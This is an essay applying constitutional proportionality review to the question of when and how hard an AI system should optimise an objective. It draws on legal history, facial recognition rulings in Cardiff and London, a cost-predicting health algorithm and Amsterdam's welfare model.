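# Proportionality review as a test for whether an AI system should optimise a given objective

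## Optimisation and the four questions courts ask

Proportionality is the test that many constitutional courts use to decide whether a government may limit a person's rights. The court asks whether the measure has a legitimate aim, whether it helps to achieve that aim, whether something less harmful would work as well, and whether the gain justifies the harm. The test comes from German law. *Proportionality Balancing and Global Constitutionalism* (Stone Sweet and Mathews, 2008) reports that virtually every effective system of constitutional justice had adopted it by the end of the 1990s, with the partial exception of the United States.

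Judges developed the test by reviewing police orders and statutes. Public bodies and companies now hand some decisions to AI systems, many of which optimise, meaning they search for whatever scores highest on a measure such as fraud detected or minutes saved. Such a system can limit the same rights that a statute can, including privacy and equal treatment. We can therefore ask whether the courts' four questions could also settle when an AI system should optimise an objective, and how hard it should pursue it.

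### Options, an objective and limits

Optimisation means searching a set of options for the one that scores best on a stated measure, within stated limits. When a navigation app plans a driver's route to work, the options are all the sequences of streets from home to the office. The measure, called the objective function, is predicted driving time, which the app minimises. The limits are one-way streets, closed roads and perhaps the driver's wish to avoid tolls. In symbols, if A is the set of options that respect the limits and f(x) is the score of option x, the optimiser looks for the x in A with the highest f(x), or the lowest where less is better. Somebody has to choose each of these parts, and changing any of them can change the result. If the town closes a street on the chosen route, the app finds another route even though its objective function is the same.

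Predicted driving time is also a proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of the real goal. The driver wants to arrive on time and in a tolerable mood. The app has no measure of that, so its designers had it use a forecast of how many minutes the drive will take.

Optimisation pressure is how far a system searches or trains towards the highest score. Suppose one version of the app compares three main roads and finds a 29-minute route. Another version, with the same objective function and limits, checks every side street and finds a route that takes 28 minutes and 40 seconds, down a lane past a primary school. The harder search saves the driver twenty seconds, which may be less than the forecast error, and sends a stream of cars past the school.

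Whether to optimise an objective at all is a separate decision from how hard to optimise it. For example, minimising predicted driving time may be well worth pursuing when a system directs traffic across a town's three main roads, but not when it sends cars down every lane. A proportionality test therefore has to treat each level of optimisation pressure as a separate measure, with its own gain and harm. No constitutional court will hear a case about twenty seconds of driving time, but the same reasoning applies when a system maximises fraud detected and the people affected are benefit claimants under investigation.

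### From police orders to constitutional rights

Early on, the test was largely about how far the state may go. German jurists of the late eighteenth century wanted a principle for the police power, which then covered nearly everything the state did for public welfare and safety. Günther Heinrich von Berg's first law was that this power "may go no farther than its own goals require". Carl Gottlieb Svarez drafted the Prussian General Law of 1794, which directed the police to take the "necessary measures" for public peace, security and order.

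Those words could not be enforced until Prussia's Higher Administrative Court began work in 1875. By the 1880s, as Stone Sweet and Mathews recount, the court was annulling police measures that went further than necessary. In one case of 1886, the police had ordered a landowner to remove a post from the edge of his property because people might walk into it. The court held that lighting the post after dark would have been enough. In another case, the police had closed a shop whose owner sold brandy without a licence, when they needed only to stop the brandy sales. Both measures served a proper aim and worked, but the police lost because they had done more than the aim required. One could object to the app that checks every lane on similar grounds.

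Balancing was added later. Rupprecht Krauss, who coined the phrase "proportionality in the narrow sense" in a 1953 dissertation, pointed out that a test that stopped at necessity would let a trivial public interest justify a severe infringement if nothing milder would serve it. The detour down the school lane would pass such a test however little time it saved, because no main road is as fast. Peter Lerche added in 1961 that officials could present any measure as necessary if they defined its purpose widely enough. The same is true of optimisers. If a system's purpose is "the highest possible score", every step that raises the score is necessary, so the necessity stage cannot rule any of them out.

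West Germany's Federal Constitutional Court first separated necessity from balancing in its 1958 pharmacy ruling, which concerned a Bavarian law that restricted the freedom to choose an occupation by regulating pharmacies. In 1965 the court said that proportionality had constitutional status, but cited no authority for this.

Canada's Supreme Court adopted much the same sequence in *R v Oakes* (1986), again without mentioning where it came from. The Narcotics Act presumed that anyone found in possession of drugs was trafficking in them, unless the accused produced evidence to the contrary. Mr Oakes argued that this violated the presumption of innocence. The court accepted that protecting society from drug trafficking was important enough to override a right in some cases, but it struck the provision down because it found it irrational to infer an intent to traffic from possession of a very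 small quantity. In optimisation terms, Parliament had used possession as a proxy for trafficking, and the proxy was bad for small amounts. According to Department of Justice Canada's *Section 1*, a guide to the clause of the Charter of Rights and Freedoms applied in *Oakes*, a presumption now passes the suitability stage if it is a logical way of reaching the legislature's goal, and judges instead examine its internal logic later in the test.

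Several articles of the European Convention of 1950, including those on private life and free expression, allow restrictions that are "prescribed by law", pursue a legitimate aim and are "necessary in a democratic society". The European Court of Human Rights reads proportionality into that last phrase. *Mining Legal Arguments in Court Decisions* (2022), which labels passages of the court's judgments by their step in the argument, includes one in which the judges say the phrase requires a rational connection between the measure and its aim.

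In its full form, as Stone Sweet and Mathews set it out, the test runs in this order:

1. Legitimate aim. The court checks that the constitution permits the government to act for this purpose. Canadian judges ask for an aim that is "pressing and substantial".
2. Suitability. The measure must have a rational connection to the aim. The bar is low: in Canada the government need show only that it is reasonable to suppose that the measure may further the goal.
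3. Necessity. No less harmful measure would achieve the aim equally well. Canadian courts soften this by accepting any choice within a range of reasonable alternatives.
4. Balancing. The court weighs the benefits of the measure against the cost of infringing the right.

A measure that fails at one stage is disproportionate, and the court need not go on to the next. By the balancing stage, judges have in principle already ruled out any harm that does not serve the objective, leaving a real trade-off. In Canada, measures seldom fail only at balancing. Department of Justice Canada lists a single Supreme Court decision, *R v K.R.J.* (2016), in which a measure passed every earlier stage but failed this one.

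### Three stages or four, and who has to prove what

Not all courts and scholars divide the test into four questions. Menéndez González and Syrrakos (2024), in *Preserving Public Values in The Automated State*, describe three: whether the measure can serve a legitimate goal, whether it is needed for that, and whether it weighs too heavily on the individual. This makes the aim part of the suitability question. The *Oakes* court also counted three, because it treated the importance of the aim as a threshold and used the name "proportionality test" only for the remaining questions. Stone Sweet and Mathews report that the European Court of Human Rights and the courts of the European Union normally leave out the aim stage. For the former, this can only be a difference in labelling, since the Convention's articles themselves require a legitimate aim. *Mining Legal Arguments in Court Decisions*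 keeps legitimate purpose as a step and puts necessity and balancing under one label. Legal philosophers have not agreed on a structure either, and *Clarifying the Necessity Requirement in Proportionality Testing* (2025) calls the debate "far from settled".

For courts, the number of questions matters little as long as none is dropped. For an optimising system, there is good reason to keep the question of aim separate from suitability, because merging them makes it easy to take the objective function as given and ask only whether the system raises the score. Canadian law guards against the equivalent mistake in legislation by requiring that a law's stated objective not simply describe the means the legislature chose. "To minimise predicted driving time", for example, describes a means to an aim such as getting people to work with less of their day lost.

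Legality is a separate condition that comes earlier. In Canada a limit on a right must be "prescribed by law" before the government may try to justify it. The limit can come from a statute, a regulation, the common law, or a government policy that is binding, general, precise and open to the public. A rule too vague to give an intelligible standard does not count. *Normative Challenges of Risk Regulation of Artificial Intelligence and Automated Decision-Making* (2022) notes that Article 52 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights likewise requires a legal basis alongside necessity and proportionality. Legality is separate because it concerns who set the limit and whether people could know of it. A well-aimed and mild measure can still fail if nobody with the power to authorise it did so, and courts have decided some cases on automated systems on this ground.

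The burden of justification falls on the side that wants the limit. In Canada, the person who complains must first establish that a right has been limited. The government then usually has to justify the limit on the balance of probabilities. Courts generally expect cogent evidence, including social science where it exists, but reason and logic may suffice where the evidence is inconclusive. Two centuries earlier, Svarez similarly held that freedom should prevail unless the public good obviously outweighed it. However, de Hert (2024), in *Proportionality in Modern Regulatory States Confused about Priorities*, argues that European courts often reason without a strict structure, despite what the academic literature suggests, and leave the burden of proof vague.

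Applied to AI, the Canadian rule would require the operator who sets the objective to show that optimising it is justified, rather than requiring the people affected to show that it is not. This assumes the operator has looked into the matter. Menéndez González and Syrrakos recall that the British Home Office relied on an American test provider's voice recognition technology to identify cheating in an English test, without directly examining whether it was suitable, and wrongly deported thousands of people as a result.

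### Who has proposed the test for AI

The most prominent proposal is UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), which its member states adopted in November 2021. Under the Recommendation, those who choose to use AI should justify both that choice and their choice of method. The method should be appropriate and proportional to a given legitimate aim, must not violate or abuse human rights, and should suit the context and rest on rigorous science. The document's list of AI methods includes optimisation, so the rule applies to the decision to optimise.

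UNESCO's test differs from what courts do in several ways. A court waits until somebody shows a limit on a right, whereas UNESCO wants a justification for every use of AI and includes harm to communities and the environment. Its human rights condition reads as an absolute ban, where a court would weigh the right. But another paragraph allows limitations on rights that have a lawful basis and are reasonable, necessary and proportionate, so the condition presumably bars only unjustified limitations, and the ordinary test is still needed to identify them. On balancing, the document offers only the word "proportional", with no guidance on how to weigh. It rules out social scoring and mass surveillance without any weighing. The document is voluntary. It addresses companies as well as states, but it names no judge and sets no standard of proof.

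The Recommendation goes furthest where it states that no process in the life cycle of an AI system shall exceed what is necessary to achieve legitimate aims. The life cycle runs from research and design to operation, and includes training. On a natural reading, a developer breaks this rule by training a system towards its objective beyond the point that the aim requires. The rule would therefore limit optimisation pressure, although the Recommendation does not state this explicitly.

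*Proportionality principle for the ethics of artificial intelligence* (Karliuk, 2023) addresses the problem that ethical frameworks for AI list many principles but seldom specify which should give way when they conflict. Karliuk proposes resolving these conflicts through a proportionality review with tests of necessity, desirability and suitability, and wants the review to cover the environmental harm from the dominant AI methods too. The named tests omit legitimate aim and add desirability, which is not a stage that courts use but is closest to balancing. Courts weigh a government's measure against a person's right, whereas Karliuk weighs one ethical principle against another. Karliuk also argues that at least some conflicts between principles are false dichotomies, in which case no weighing is needed.

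The commentary begins with the justification of particular AI methods and suggests extending it to the use of AI itself for a given purpose, which is the question of whether to optimise at all. Karliuk states that the commentary is not an interpretation of the UNESCO Recommendation's own principle.

More recent work applies proportionality to the rules around AI. Mougán, Morlock and colleagues (2026), in *The Science and Practice of Proportionality in AI Risk Evaluations*, want the evaluations that regulators require to yield meaningful information about risk without an excessive burden. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) applies all four stages of the test to a cap on the load that submissions may place on an institution's reviewers. The aim of preserving real review is legitimate, and the cap is suitable because it bounds the load by construction. It is necessary only against certain threats. The balancing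 stage reveals a problem with making oversized submissions wait. A submission at eight times the threshold would wait sixteen hours, which may be too long for an applicant with a good reason for a complex filing. The paper therefore recommends a maximum wait and provisions for hardship. The measure tested here is a restriction, and a further step is needed to apply the same test to an optimiser.

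Two papers supply parts of that step. *Formalising Anti-Discrimination Law in Automated Decision Systems* (2024) ties the legitimate aim to the choice of what a model predicts. For example, a lender may legitimately want its loans repaid, and a model that predicts repayment serves that aim. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) addresses the evidence an institution needs. The institution has to connect the claimed benefits to the proposed use, and compare the system with existing practice and with less intrusive alternatives in the setting where it will run. If a benefit depends on inferring something about a person, doubt about the inference counts against the measure's suitability. The questions in the table extend these points to the objective function and the optimisation pressure behind it.

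| Stage | Question for an optimising system | For the navigation app |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimate aim | What is the objective function for, and may the operator pursue that purpose at a cost to people's rights? | May the operator shorten drivers' journeys at the expense of people along the route? |
| Suitability | Does a higher score bring the aim closer in the setting where the system will run? | Do routes with a lower predicted time get drivers there sooner? |
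| Necessity | Would another objective, a tighter limit, less optimisation pressure or no optimisation achieve the aim as well with less harm? | Would a search confined to the main roads do as well? |
| Balancing | Does the gain from this objective, at this level of pressure, justify the harm that remains? | Do twenty seconds justify the traffic past the school? |

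## Is the objective one that may be pursued?

At the legitimate-aim stage, English judges follow the Supreme Court's 2013 ruling in *Bank Mellat* and ask whether the objective is important enough to justify limiting a fundamental right. For a statute or a police order, they work out what the government was trying to do. With an optimising system, the operator's stated purpose can differ from the objective function the system follows.

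### Why states seldom fail

The European Convention lists the purposes for which a state may interfere with private life: national security, public safety, the country's economic well-being, the prevention of disorder or crime, the protection of health or morals, and the protection of other people's rights. Almost any police or welfare system would probably fit at least one of these, so claimants gain little by contesting the aim. In the Court of Appeal case *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020), which concerned live facial recognition in Cardiff, neither side disputed that the aim was important enough or that the technology was rationally connected to it.

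States do fail this test when the purpose itself is objectionable. Canada's Supreme Court struck down the Lord's Day Act in *R v Big M Drug Mart* (1985) because Parliament had passed it to make people observe the Christian Sabbath. Defenders of the Act said it now gave everyone a secular day of rest. The court replied that a law keeps the purpose Parliament had when enacting it, so the state cannot substitute a better one later.

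Few operators of AI systems will have a purpose as plainly improper as that. Most will say, usually truthfully, that they are preventing crime or improving health. But "preventing crime" supports a street lamp, a patrol and a camera that scans every passer-by equally well. This matters less with an ordinary measure, such as a police order, because the court can read the order and test it at the later stages. It matters more with an optimiser, because the system picks options according to its objective function and never receives the stated purpose.

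### From the stated aim to the objective function

South Wales Police had several purposes. The broad aim was to prevent and detect crime. Each deployment was meant to find people on a watchlist, which held photographs of between 400 and 800 people. The force also intended the system to process as many people as possible each time. It could scan 50 faces a second, and the Court of Appeal estimated that it scanned around 500,000 across about 50 deployments in 2017 and 2018. The overwhelming majority belonged to people of no interest to the police.

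Officers chose where to put the cameras, so the system was not an optimiser in the full sense. But "as many individuals as possible" has the form of an objective function, and maximising it may not serve the aim of finding wanted people. Scanning more faces helps only if wanted people are in the crowd. A team that maximised faces scanned would park its van outside the busiest shop in Cardiff, even if it could find more wanted people somewhere much quieter. The court recorded the force's intention as a fact about the system. Because the aim was undisputed, the court had no occasion to ask whether scanning as many people as possible was itself a legitimate objective.

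A proportionality review of an optimiser should examine both the stated aim and the objective function. If it examined only the aim, an operator could pass by attaching any objective function to a respectable aim. The reviewer also needs to know the aim to judge whether an objective function, such as the number of faces scanned, is legitimate. The reviewer has to decide whether the aim could justify limiting a right, and then whether somebody who pursued the objective function exactly as written would still be pursuing that aim. Reviewers can often settle this by reading the design documents before the system runs. The suitability stage addresses the empirical question of whether higher scores advance the aim in practice.

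### Where designers put their values

Laufer, Gilbert and Nissenbaum (2023), in *Optimization's Neglected Normative Commitments*, examine the choices people make when they turn a real decision into an optimisation problem. They argue that being optimal does not by itself justify a decision, since somebody chose what to maximise, what to limit and what to ignore. They write about the ethics of modelling, so using their categories to review whether an aim is legitimate extends their argument.

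The designer must be able to quantify the objective function. If there are several goals, the designer must also combine them, which means deciding how much of one is worth how much of another. Suppose a benefits agency wants to detect fraud but also to spare claimants' time. For each way x of selecting cases, let F(x) be the fraud detected, in pounds, and H(x) the hours that claimants spend answering enquiries. The agency could maximise F(x) − wH(x), where w is the value in pounds of one hour of a claimant's time. Setting w to zero leaves claimants' time out. Any other value settles part of what a court would treat as balancing, and the designer may have chosen it quickly.

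Designers can instead treat a value as a constraint, which rules out some options but does not affect the choice among the rest. As Laufer and colleagues point out, the best-scoring option then tends to lie at the limit. If the law requires a minimum number of rent-stabilised flats in a new tower, a developer who maximises profit will build exactly that number. South Wales Police had similar constraints in its operating procedure, which capped a watchlist at 2,000 images and stated that false alerts should not exceed one in 1,000. A force that maximised matches under these rules would keep adding names until it hit one of the limits.

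Results can differ depending on which of two values is the objective and which is the constraint. In one of the paper's examples, a city can hire private transport companies that maximise profit while guaranteeing some access to poor neighbourhoods, or it can run a public agency that maximises access within a budget. Both arrangements consider access and money, but the companies aim for profit and will supply no more access than the contract demands. A reviewer who checked only whether the companies' model takes access into account would miss this.

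Whether a right belongs in the objective function or in a constraint depends on the right and on how tight the constraint is. A car company that made safety its sole objective would sell cars that never move, because a parked car is the safest, and a police force that maximised privacy would switch off its cameras. A right in the objective function can also be outweighed by a large enough gain elsewhere, whereas a hard constraint cannot. At the legitimate-aim stage, the reviewer needs to know which values the system maximises and which it only keeps within bounds.

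Values left out of the formula are harder to spot. Laufer and colleagues describe a shirt company that minimises the cost of its textiles and so switches to a factory with dangerous working conditions. The omission was careless if the designer did not know about the conditions, and deliberate if the designer did. The formula is the same either way, so a reviewer would need evidence about the people who built the model, such as records of what they considered and rejected. That evidence bears directly on legitimate aim, because an operator that deliberately left out a known harm may have been pursuing an aim other than the one it states.

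### A health algorithm that predicted cost

The best-known case of a proxy that changed the aim comes from American health care. Hospitals and insurers run programmes that give extra nursing and appointments to patients with complex needs, and many use commercial software to choose the patients. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines one widely used product at a large academic hospital, using data on 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients. The software gave each patient a risk score that predicted the cost of their care in the coming year. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for the programme, and referred those above the 55th to their doctors for consideration.

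The software did not use race as an input, and it predicted cost about equally well for Black and white patients. But Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, they had 4.8 chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for white patients. This was because spending on Black patients was about $1,800 a year lower than on white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Unequal access to care was one likely cause. In a simulation that removed the health gap between patients with equal scores, the Black share of patients the hospital automatically identified rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

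The stated aim, giving extra care to the patients who need it most, is legitimate. Predicting cost would also be legitimate if an insurer were planning next year's budget. The mistake was to use the budgeting objective to allocate care. The programme in effect selected the people on whom the health system was going to spend the most. Because the health system had been spending less on Black patients, the score reproduced that inequality. A reviewer who read only the stated aim would have approved the system, as would an engineer who checked only whether it predicted cost accurately.

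Cost was an understandable choice, since sicker people cost more on average and hospitals keep good records of what they spend. But the same data offered better options. When the researchers trained new models, Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group if the model predicted total cost, and 26.7% if it predicted the number of active chronic conditions. The manufacturer then worked with them on a measure that combined health and cost, which reduced the bias by 84%. Even a count of chronic conditions is a proxy, since a patient has to see a doctor to get a diagnosis. If Black patients were less likely to have their illnesses diagnosed, the true gap was larger than the study found.

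### Legality and the Cardiff cameras

A measure with a legitimate aim can still fail the prior condition of legality. Under the European Convention on Human Rights, an interference with private life must be "in accordance with the law", which means the law cannot give officials so much discretion that the scope of a power depends on who applies it.

In 2020, the Court of Appeal ruled against South Wales Police over its use of facial recognition, because the legal framework left too much discretion to individual officers over who could go on a watchlist and where they could use the cameras. A lower court had found the framework sufficient. Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner in Cardiff, had challenged the force's use of the technology in a shopping street in December 2017 and outside a defence exhibition in March 2018. The software compared each face with the watchlist and produced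 a similarity score, and an officer checked any match that scored above a threshold.

One of the force's documents said the technology could be used to look for people suspected of offences, people wanted on warrants, vulnerable people and "other persons where intelligence is required". The judges accepted all of these categories except the last, which could cover anybody of interest to the police. The force could cite little on where the technology could be used beyond a statement that it had tried it at all types of event, from concerts to indoor arenas. Published local policies could have been enough, without a new statute, if they had set out the terms on which officers were to use their discretion. The force had also failed to carry out a proper data protection impact assessment and to meet its duty to consider equality. Tomlinson (2020), in *Use of automatic facial recognition technology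 unlawful*, calls the case the first successful legal challenge to the technology.

For an optimiser, a comparable rule would require somebody with authority to publish the objective and the limits that determine whom the system affects. It would probably not cover every parameter. The lower court had thought that legislation did not need to fix the software's sensitivity settings, and the appeal was decided on the questions of who and where.

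The cameras had already failed the legality test, so the Court of Appeal did not need to consider proportionality, but it did so because it had heard full argument. Bridges's lawyers contested only the balancing stage. They said the lower court should have counted the effect on everyone who walked past, not just on Bridges. The judges disagreed. The software had deleted his data almost instantly, so the effect on him was negligible. They said that balancing is "not a mathematical" exercise, and that a negligible effect does not gain weight because many people experience it.

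The court applied this reasoning to two particular deployments and a complaint about one man's rights. If the reasoning applied generally, an operator could scan millions of people without the number ever counting against it. But the court accepted that where the challenge is to a general measure, such as a policy or a statute, it may well be right to assess the impact on everyone affected. An objective function that a system applies to the whole public looks more like a policy than a single deployment in Cardiff, so the ruling leaves room to assess its impact on everyone.

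### A lawful policy that no court has found proportionate

London's Metropolitan Police also uses live facial recognition. In February 2024 its system matched Shaun Thompson, a volunteer who works with young people at risk of violence, to a watchlist photograph of his brother. Officers near London Bridge questioned him and threatened him with arrest when he refused to give fingerprints. He and Silkie Carlo, director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch, sued. The police then reviewed their rules, adopted a new policy in September 2024 and paid Thompson a settlement. The claimants then challenged the new policy, and Holgate and Farbey (2026) dismissed the claim on 21 April 2026 in *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis*.

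The two High Court judges noted that the policy had a broad stated purpose of locating wanted or missing people, and perhaps also deterring crime. But the policy allows the cameras in only three situations: at hotspots for crime or missing people, in certain security operations, and where specific intelligence suggests that someone on a watchlist will be present. It also sets out who may go on each kind of watchlist. The judges held that these rules were clear enough to prevent arbitrary decisions.

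The policy uses a scoring system to define crime hotspots. The police divide London into hexagons 400 metres across and score each one on the number of crimes over three years, the harm those crimes did, and the number of days on which they occurred. The scores of neighbouring hexagons count too. A hexagon qualifies if its crime rate, or the rate at which crime is rising there, is in the top quarter for the local police command area. Every part of this involves a choice of the kind Laufer and colleagues describe, such as how much worse to rate a stabbing than a theft, or whether to set the threshold at the top quarter or the top tenth.

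Holgate and Farbey did not review those choices. They called the top quarter a policy decision that the claimants had not challenged, and said that the difference between a quarter and a tenth was irrelevant to arbitrariness. Martin Utley, a professor of operational research, had estimated for the claimants that the police could deploy in 85% of their district, or 62% if one counted only roads. The police said that the parts of crime hotspots where they could deploy made up 7.6% of London. The judges refused to admit Utley's reports, partly because the share of the city that a policy covers does not determine whether it is lawful. On this approach, a published, precise objective function can meet the legality requirement even if it is a poor choice.

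The claimants raised no argument about proportionality, so the ruling does not show that the system is proportionate. The judges said so, describing legality as a question that comes first. They also said they had not been asked whether long watchlists, which may include people with no link to the area, are an effective style of policing. That question belongs to the suitability stage. Under the policy, the authorising officer must apply a proportionality test before each deployment, and the judges treated this as a safeguard. But as the law blog Inforrm points out, they did not examine whether any specific deployment was proportionate.

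The judgment contains figures a court would need for that. Between 11 September 2024 and 10 May 2025, the police carried out 130 deployments and analysed the faces of 1,707,194 people, about 13,000 per deployment. The average watchlist had 15,537 entries, roughly 20 to 40 times as many as in South Wales. On average, the system identified 0.06% of the people on the list, or roughly nine per deployment.

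False alerts were rare. From January to 10 September 2024 there was one for every 33,435 faces, and they made up 2.1% of all alerts. During July the police raised the similarity threshold from 0.6 to 0.64, which reduces false alerts but makes the software miss more of the people it should find. From 11 September to the end of the year, none of the 453 alerts was false. From January to 10 October 2025 there were twelve false alerts, and in four of them officers did not approach the person. Longer watchlists make false alerts more likely. In tests at a threshold of 0.6, the National Physical Laboratory found about one false match per 60,000 faces with 1,000 people on the list, and one per 6,000 with 10,000 people.

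The system looks accurate on these numbers, which would help the police at the balancing stage. But the numbers do not show whether finding about nine people justifies scanning 13,000, or whether officers could have found the same people less intrusively.

Local Government Lawyer's *High Court upholds Metropolitan Police live facial recognition policy* quotes Carlo as saying that both claimants planned to appeal. Big Brother Watch asked the public to fund the appeal in *Facial recognition fight support the appeal*. In May 2026, Inforrm still described Thompson as intending to appeal.

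SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026) reported in June that the police would mount static cameras in the West End and Soho by the end of the year. In a six-month pilot in Croydon, more than 470,000 people passed static cameras and the police made 173 arrests. Holgate and Farbey had declined to consider where permanent cameras might lead, because that would have been speculation.

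## Does optimising the objective serve the aim?

A measure passes the suitability stage if it helps achieve its aim. On a weak reading, which Canadian courts follow, it needs only some rational connection to the aim. On a more demanding reading, the operator needs evidence that the measure works where it will run.

Suppose a benefits office wants to stop paying people who are not entitled to benefits, and it uses a model to choose which applications to investigate. On the weak reading, the model passes if it finds one applicant who is not entitled, but choosing applications at random would pass too, since it would also find some. The demanding reading requires someone to show that A₁ is greater than A₀, where A₁ is how well the office achieves its aim with the model and A₀ is how well it does so without it. If the model replaces caseworkers, A₀ is what the caseworkers achieve.

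Courts have reasons to prefer the weak reading, since legislatures often have to act before good evidence exists and two stricter stages follow. But at the balancing stage a judge needs an estimate of the gain, and the operator of an optimising system will usually offer the system's accuracy. If nobody has checked whether accuracy advances the aim, the judge may be weighing a benefit that does not exist.

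### Predicting an event and preventing it

A system can predict an event very well and still do little to prevent it. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a student who is likely to drop out because they are moving to another city. Help with coursework would do much less for this student than for one who is failing.

Using invented numbers, suppose the first student has a 90% chance of dropping out without a tutor and 88% with one, while the second has a 50% chance without a tutor and 20% with one. A model that predicts risk perfectly ranks the first student higher. If the university has only one tutor and follows the ranking, it prevents 0.02 dropouts on average. Assigning the tutor to the second student would prevent 0.3. Better predictions would not help, because the predictions are already perfect. The university needs to know how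 much a tutor would reduce each student's risk, which the model was never trained to estimate.

Past decisions can also distort what a model learns. Wang and colleagues describe an algorithm that rated patients with asthma as less likely than others to return to hospital. This was true in the data, because hospitals tended to put these patients in intensive care, where they got better treatment. A hospital that used the score to decide who could do without intensive care would take away the treatment that kept their risk low. Decisions based on a prediction can also change the outcome, as when a court sets higher bail because it expects a defendant to reoffend and so makes reoffending more likely.

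Some decisions need only a prediction. Kleinberg and colleagues use the example of whether to carry an umbrella. Carrying one has no effect on the rain, so a forecast is enough. They think many policy problems are like this. Wang and colleagues, who criticise them, found none where causal modelling was unnecessary for choosing the best intervention. Even the umbrella case relies on knowing that umbrellas keep people dry, but nobody needs a study to establish that. I would place problems on a scale between the umbrella and the tutor. Checking a benefits application is fairly close to the umbrella, because whether the application contains an error doesn't depend on who checks it.

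The more recent working paper *Bridging prediction and intervention in social systems* (2025) also argues for designing and evaluating automated decision systems as interventions, instead of treating prediction as an isolated task. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* cites two experiments with language models that show a similar gap between a good score and a good result. Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave high-school students access to GPT-4 while they practised mathematics. The students did better during practice but worse than a control group once they lost access. A version with tutoring safeguards largely avoided this. Bean and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people medical scenarios. Participants with a language model identified the relevant conditions less accurately than those using their usual resources, even though the models did well on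 their own.

### The case against predictive optimisation

Wang and colleagues use the term "predictive optimization" for systems that use machine learning to predict a person's future outcome and then make a decision about that person based on the prediction. Such a system optimises the accuracy of its predictions. One example is a college that admits applicants according to their predicted first-year grades. The definition excludes navigation apps, which predict journey times rather than outcomes for individuals, and software that applies hand-written eligibility rules rather than machine learning.

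The researchers went through 387 reports, articles and web pages and found 47 possible examples. They then chose eight that were in use, widespread, important in people's lives and well enough documented to study.

| System | What it predicts | Decision that follows |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Re-arrest within two years, or failure to appear in court | Whether to release a defendant before trial, or what bail to set |
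| Allegheny Family Screening Tool | Foster care placement or repeated referrals within two years | Whether to investigate a family for child maltreatment |
| HireVue | Success after joining a firm | Whether to interview or hire someone |
| EAB Navigate | Continued enrolment or graduation | Whether to offer a student help |
| Upstart | Repayment or future salary | Whether to lend, and at what rate |
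| Facebook suicide prediction | Whether an assessor would rate someone at high risk | Whether to request a welfare check |
| Optum ImpactPro | Health care costs | Whether to give a patient extra care |
| Velogica | Death, or lapse of the policy | Whether to offer life insurance, and at what rate |

They list seven flaws that they expect in any system of this kind:

- Good predictions may not lead to good decisions, as with the tutor.
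- The target differs from what the operator cares about. Courts worry about crime, but a model has to learn from arrests, which also depend on where the police patrol.
- The training data does not match the setting. The Public Safety Assessment, another pre-trial tool, draws on 1.5 million cases from 300 US jurisdictions. In some places that use it, violent reoffending is less than a tenth as common as in those data, so its risk thresholds lead to too many detentions.
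- People's futures are hard to predict. A simple model with two inputs did almost as well as COMPAS, which had access to 137.
- Performance differs between groups, and technical adjustments cannot equalise every kind of error when the underlying rates differ.
- People need a way to challenge decisions. Providing explanations and proper appeals uses up much of the time that automation was meant to save.
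- People adapt to the score, which can make a proxy less useful the more an institution relies on it. A proposed formula for allocating kidneys would have given patients less reason to look after the kidneys they had.

Wang and colleagues found some evidence of every flaw in every system. In many cases the evidence is partial, meaning it comes from a closely related system or from their own analysis. They also chose systems with serious consequences, so the results may not apply to uses with milder consequences. A system can also have all seven flaws and still do better than whatever it replaced. The study gives good reason to doubt developers' claims, but it does not measure how far each system advanced its aim.

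The researchers conclude that predictive optimisation should be presumed illegitimate until developers and the institutions using it show how they avoid these problems. They say that civil society currently has to prove harm one system at a time. They list 27 questions for developers and would stop any developer who cannot answer them satisfactorily from proceeding. The need for justification rises when a decision has severe consequences, when a government makes it, or when people cannot go elsewhere. A travel agency that predicts who wants a holiday needs much less justification than a court that predicts whom to detain.

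This presumption resembles the Canadian rule that the government must justify a limit on a right, but it applies to a whole type of system, before anyone shows that a right is at stake. Developers claim accuracy, fairness and efficiency, and Wang and colleagues hold them to all three, which is a stricter test than suitability. A model that is no more accurate than staff could still be suitable if the aim is to save staff time and the model does so.

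### Amsterdam's welfare model

Smart Check, Amsterdam's model for predicting which welfare applications needed investigation, is a useful test because the city took more care than most. When the city started designing it in 2019, caseworkers chose which applications to send to investigators, who can demand bank statements, summon applicants and visit their homes. More than half of these investigations found no wrongdoing, according to figures from a city policy adviser reported in Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The city wanted to carry out fewer investigations and find a real problem in a larger share of them.

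The city trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations. The model used 15 characteristics, including an applicant's assets and previous benefits, and left out gender, nationality and age. An application went to investigators if its risk score exceeded 0.56, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, which analyses the code and results that the city shared.

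Before using the model on live cases, the city ran it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Staff re-examined the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. The city then reweighted the training data, which removed most of this gap. In internal tests, the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. The city projected savings of €2.4 million a year.

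The city relied on results like these in its *Researchworthiness* entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register. It stated that the model could judge better than staff which applications deserved investigation. It also claimed that using the model would be more proportionate, because greater accuracy would mean fewer unnecessary investigations. Both claims assumed that the test results would hold in live use.

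In a pilot in mid-2023, the city ran nearly 1,600 live applications through the model. It flagged more people for investigation than the old process had, and the chance that a flagged application deserved investigation barely changed. Bias also returned in the opposite direction, and women and Dutch nationals were now more likely to be wrongly flagged. The city ended the pilot that November, and the official in charge cited the bias. The project had cost roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte. The register entry, last edited in September 2025, lists the model as out of use but still includes the statement that it can outperform staff.

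Smart Check was suitable on the weak reading, since it was rationally connected to finding incorrect applications. It failed on the demanding reading because the city could not show that it did better than caseworkers, even though checking applications is one of the easier cases for prediction.

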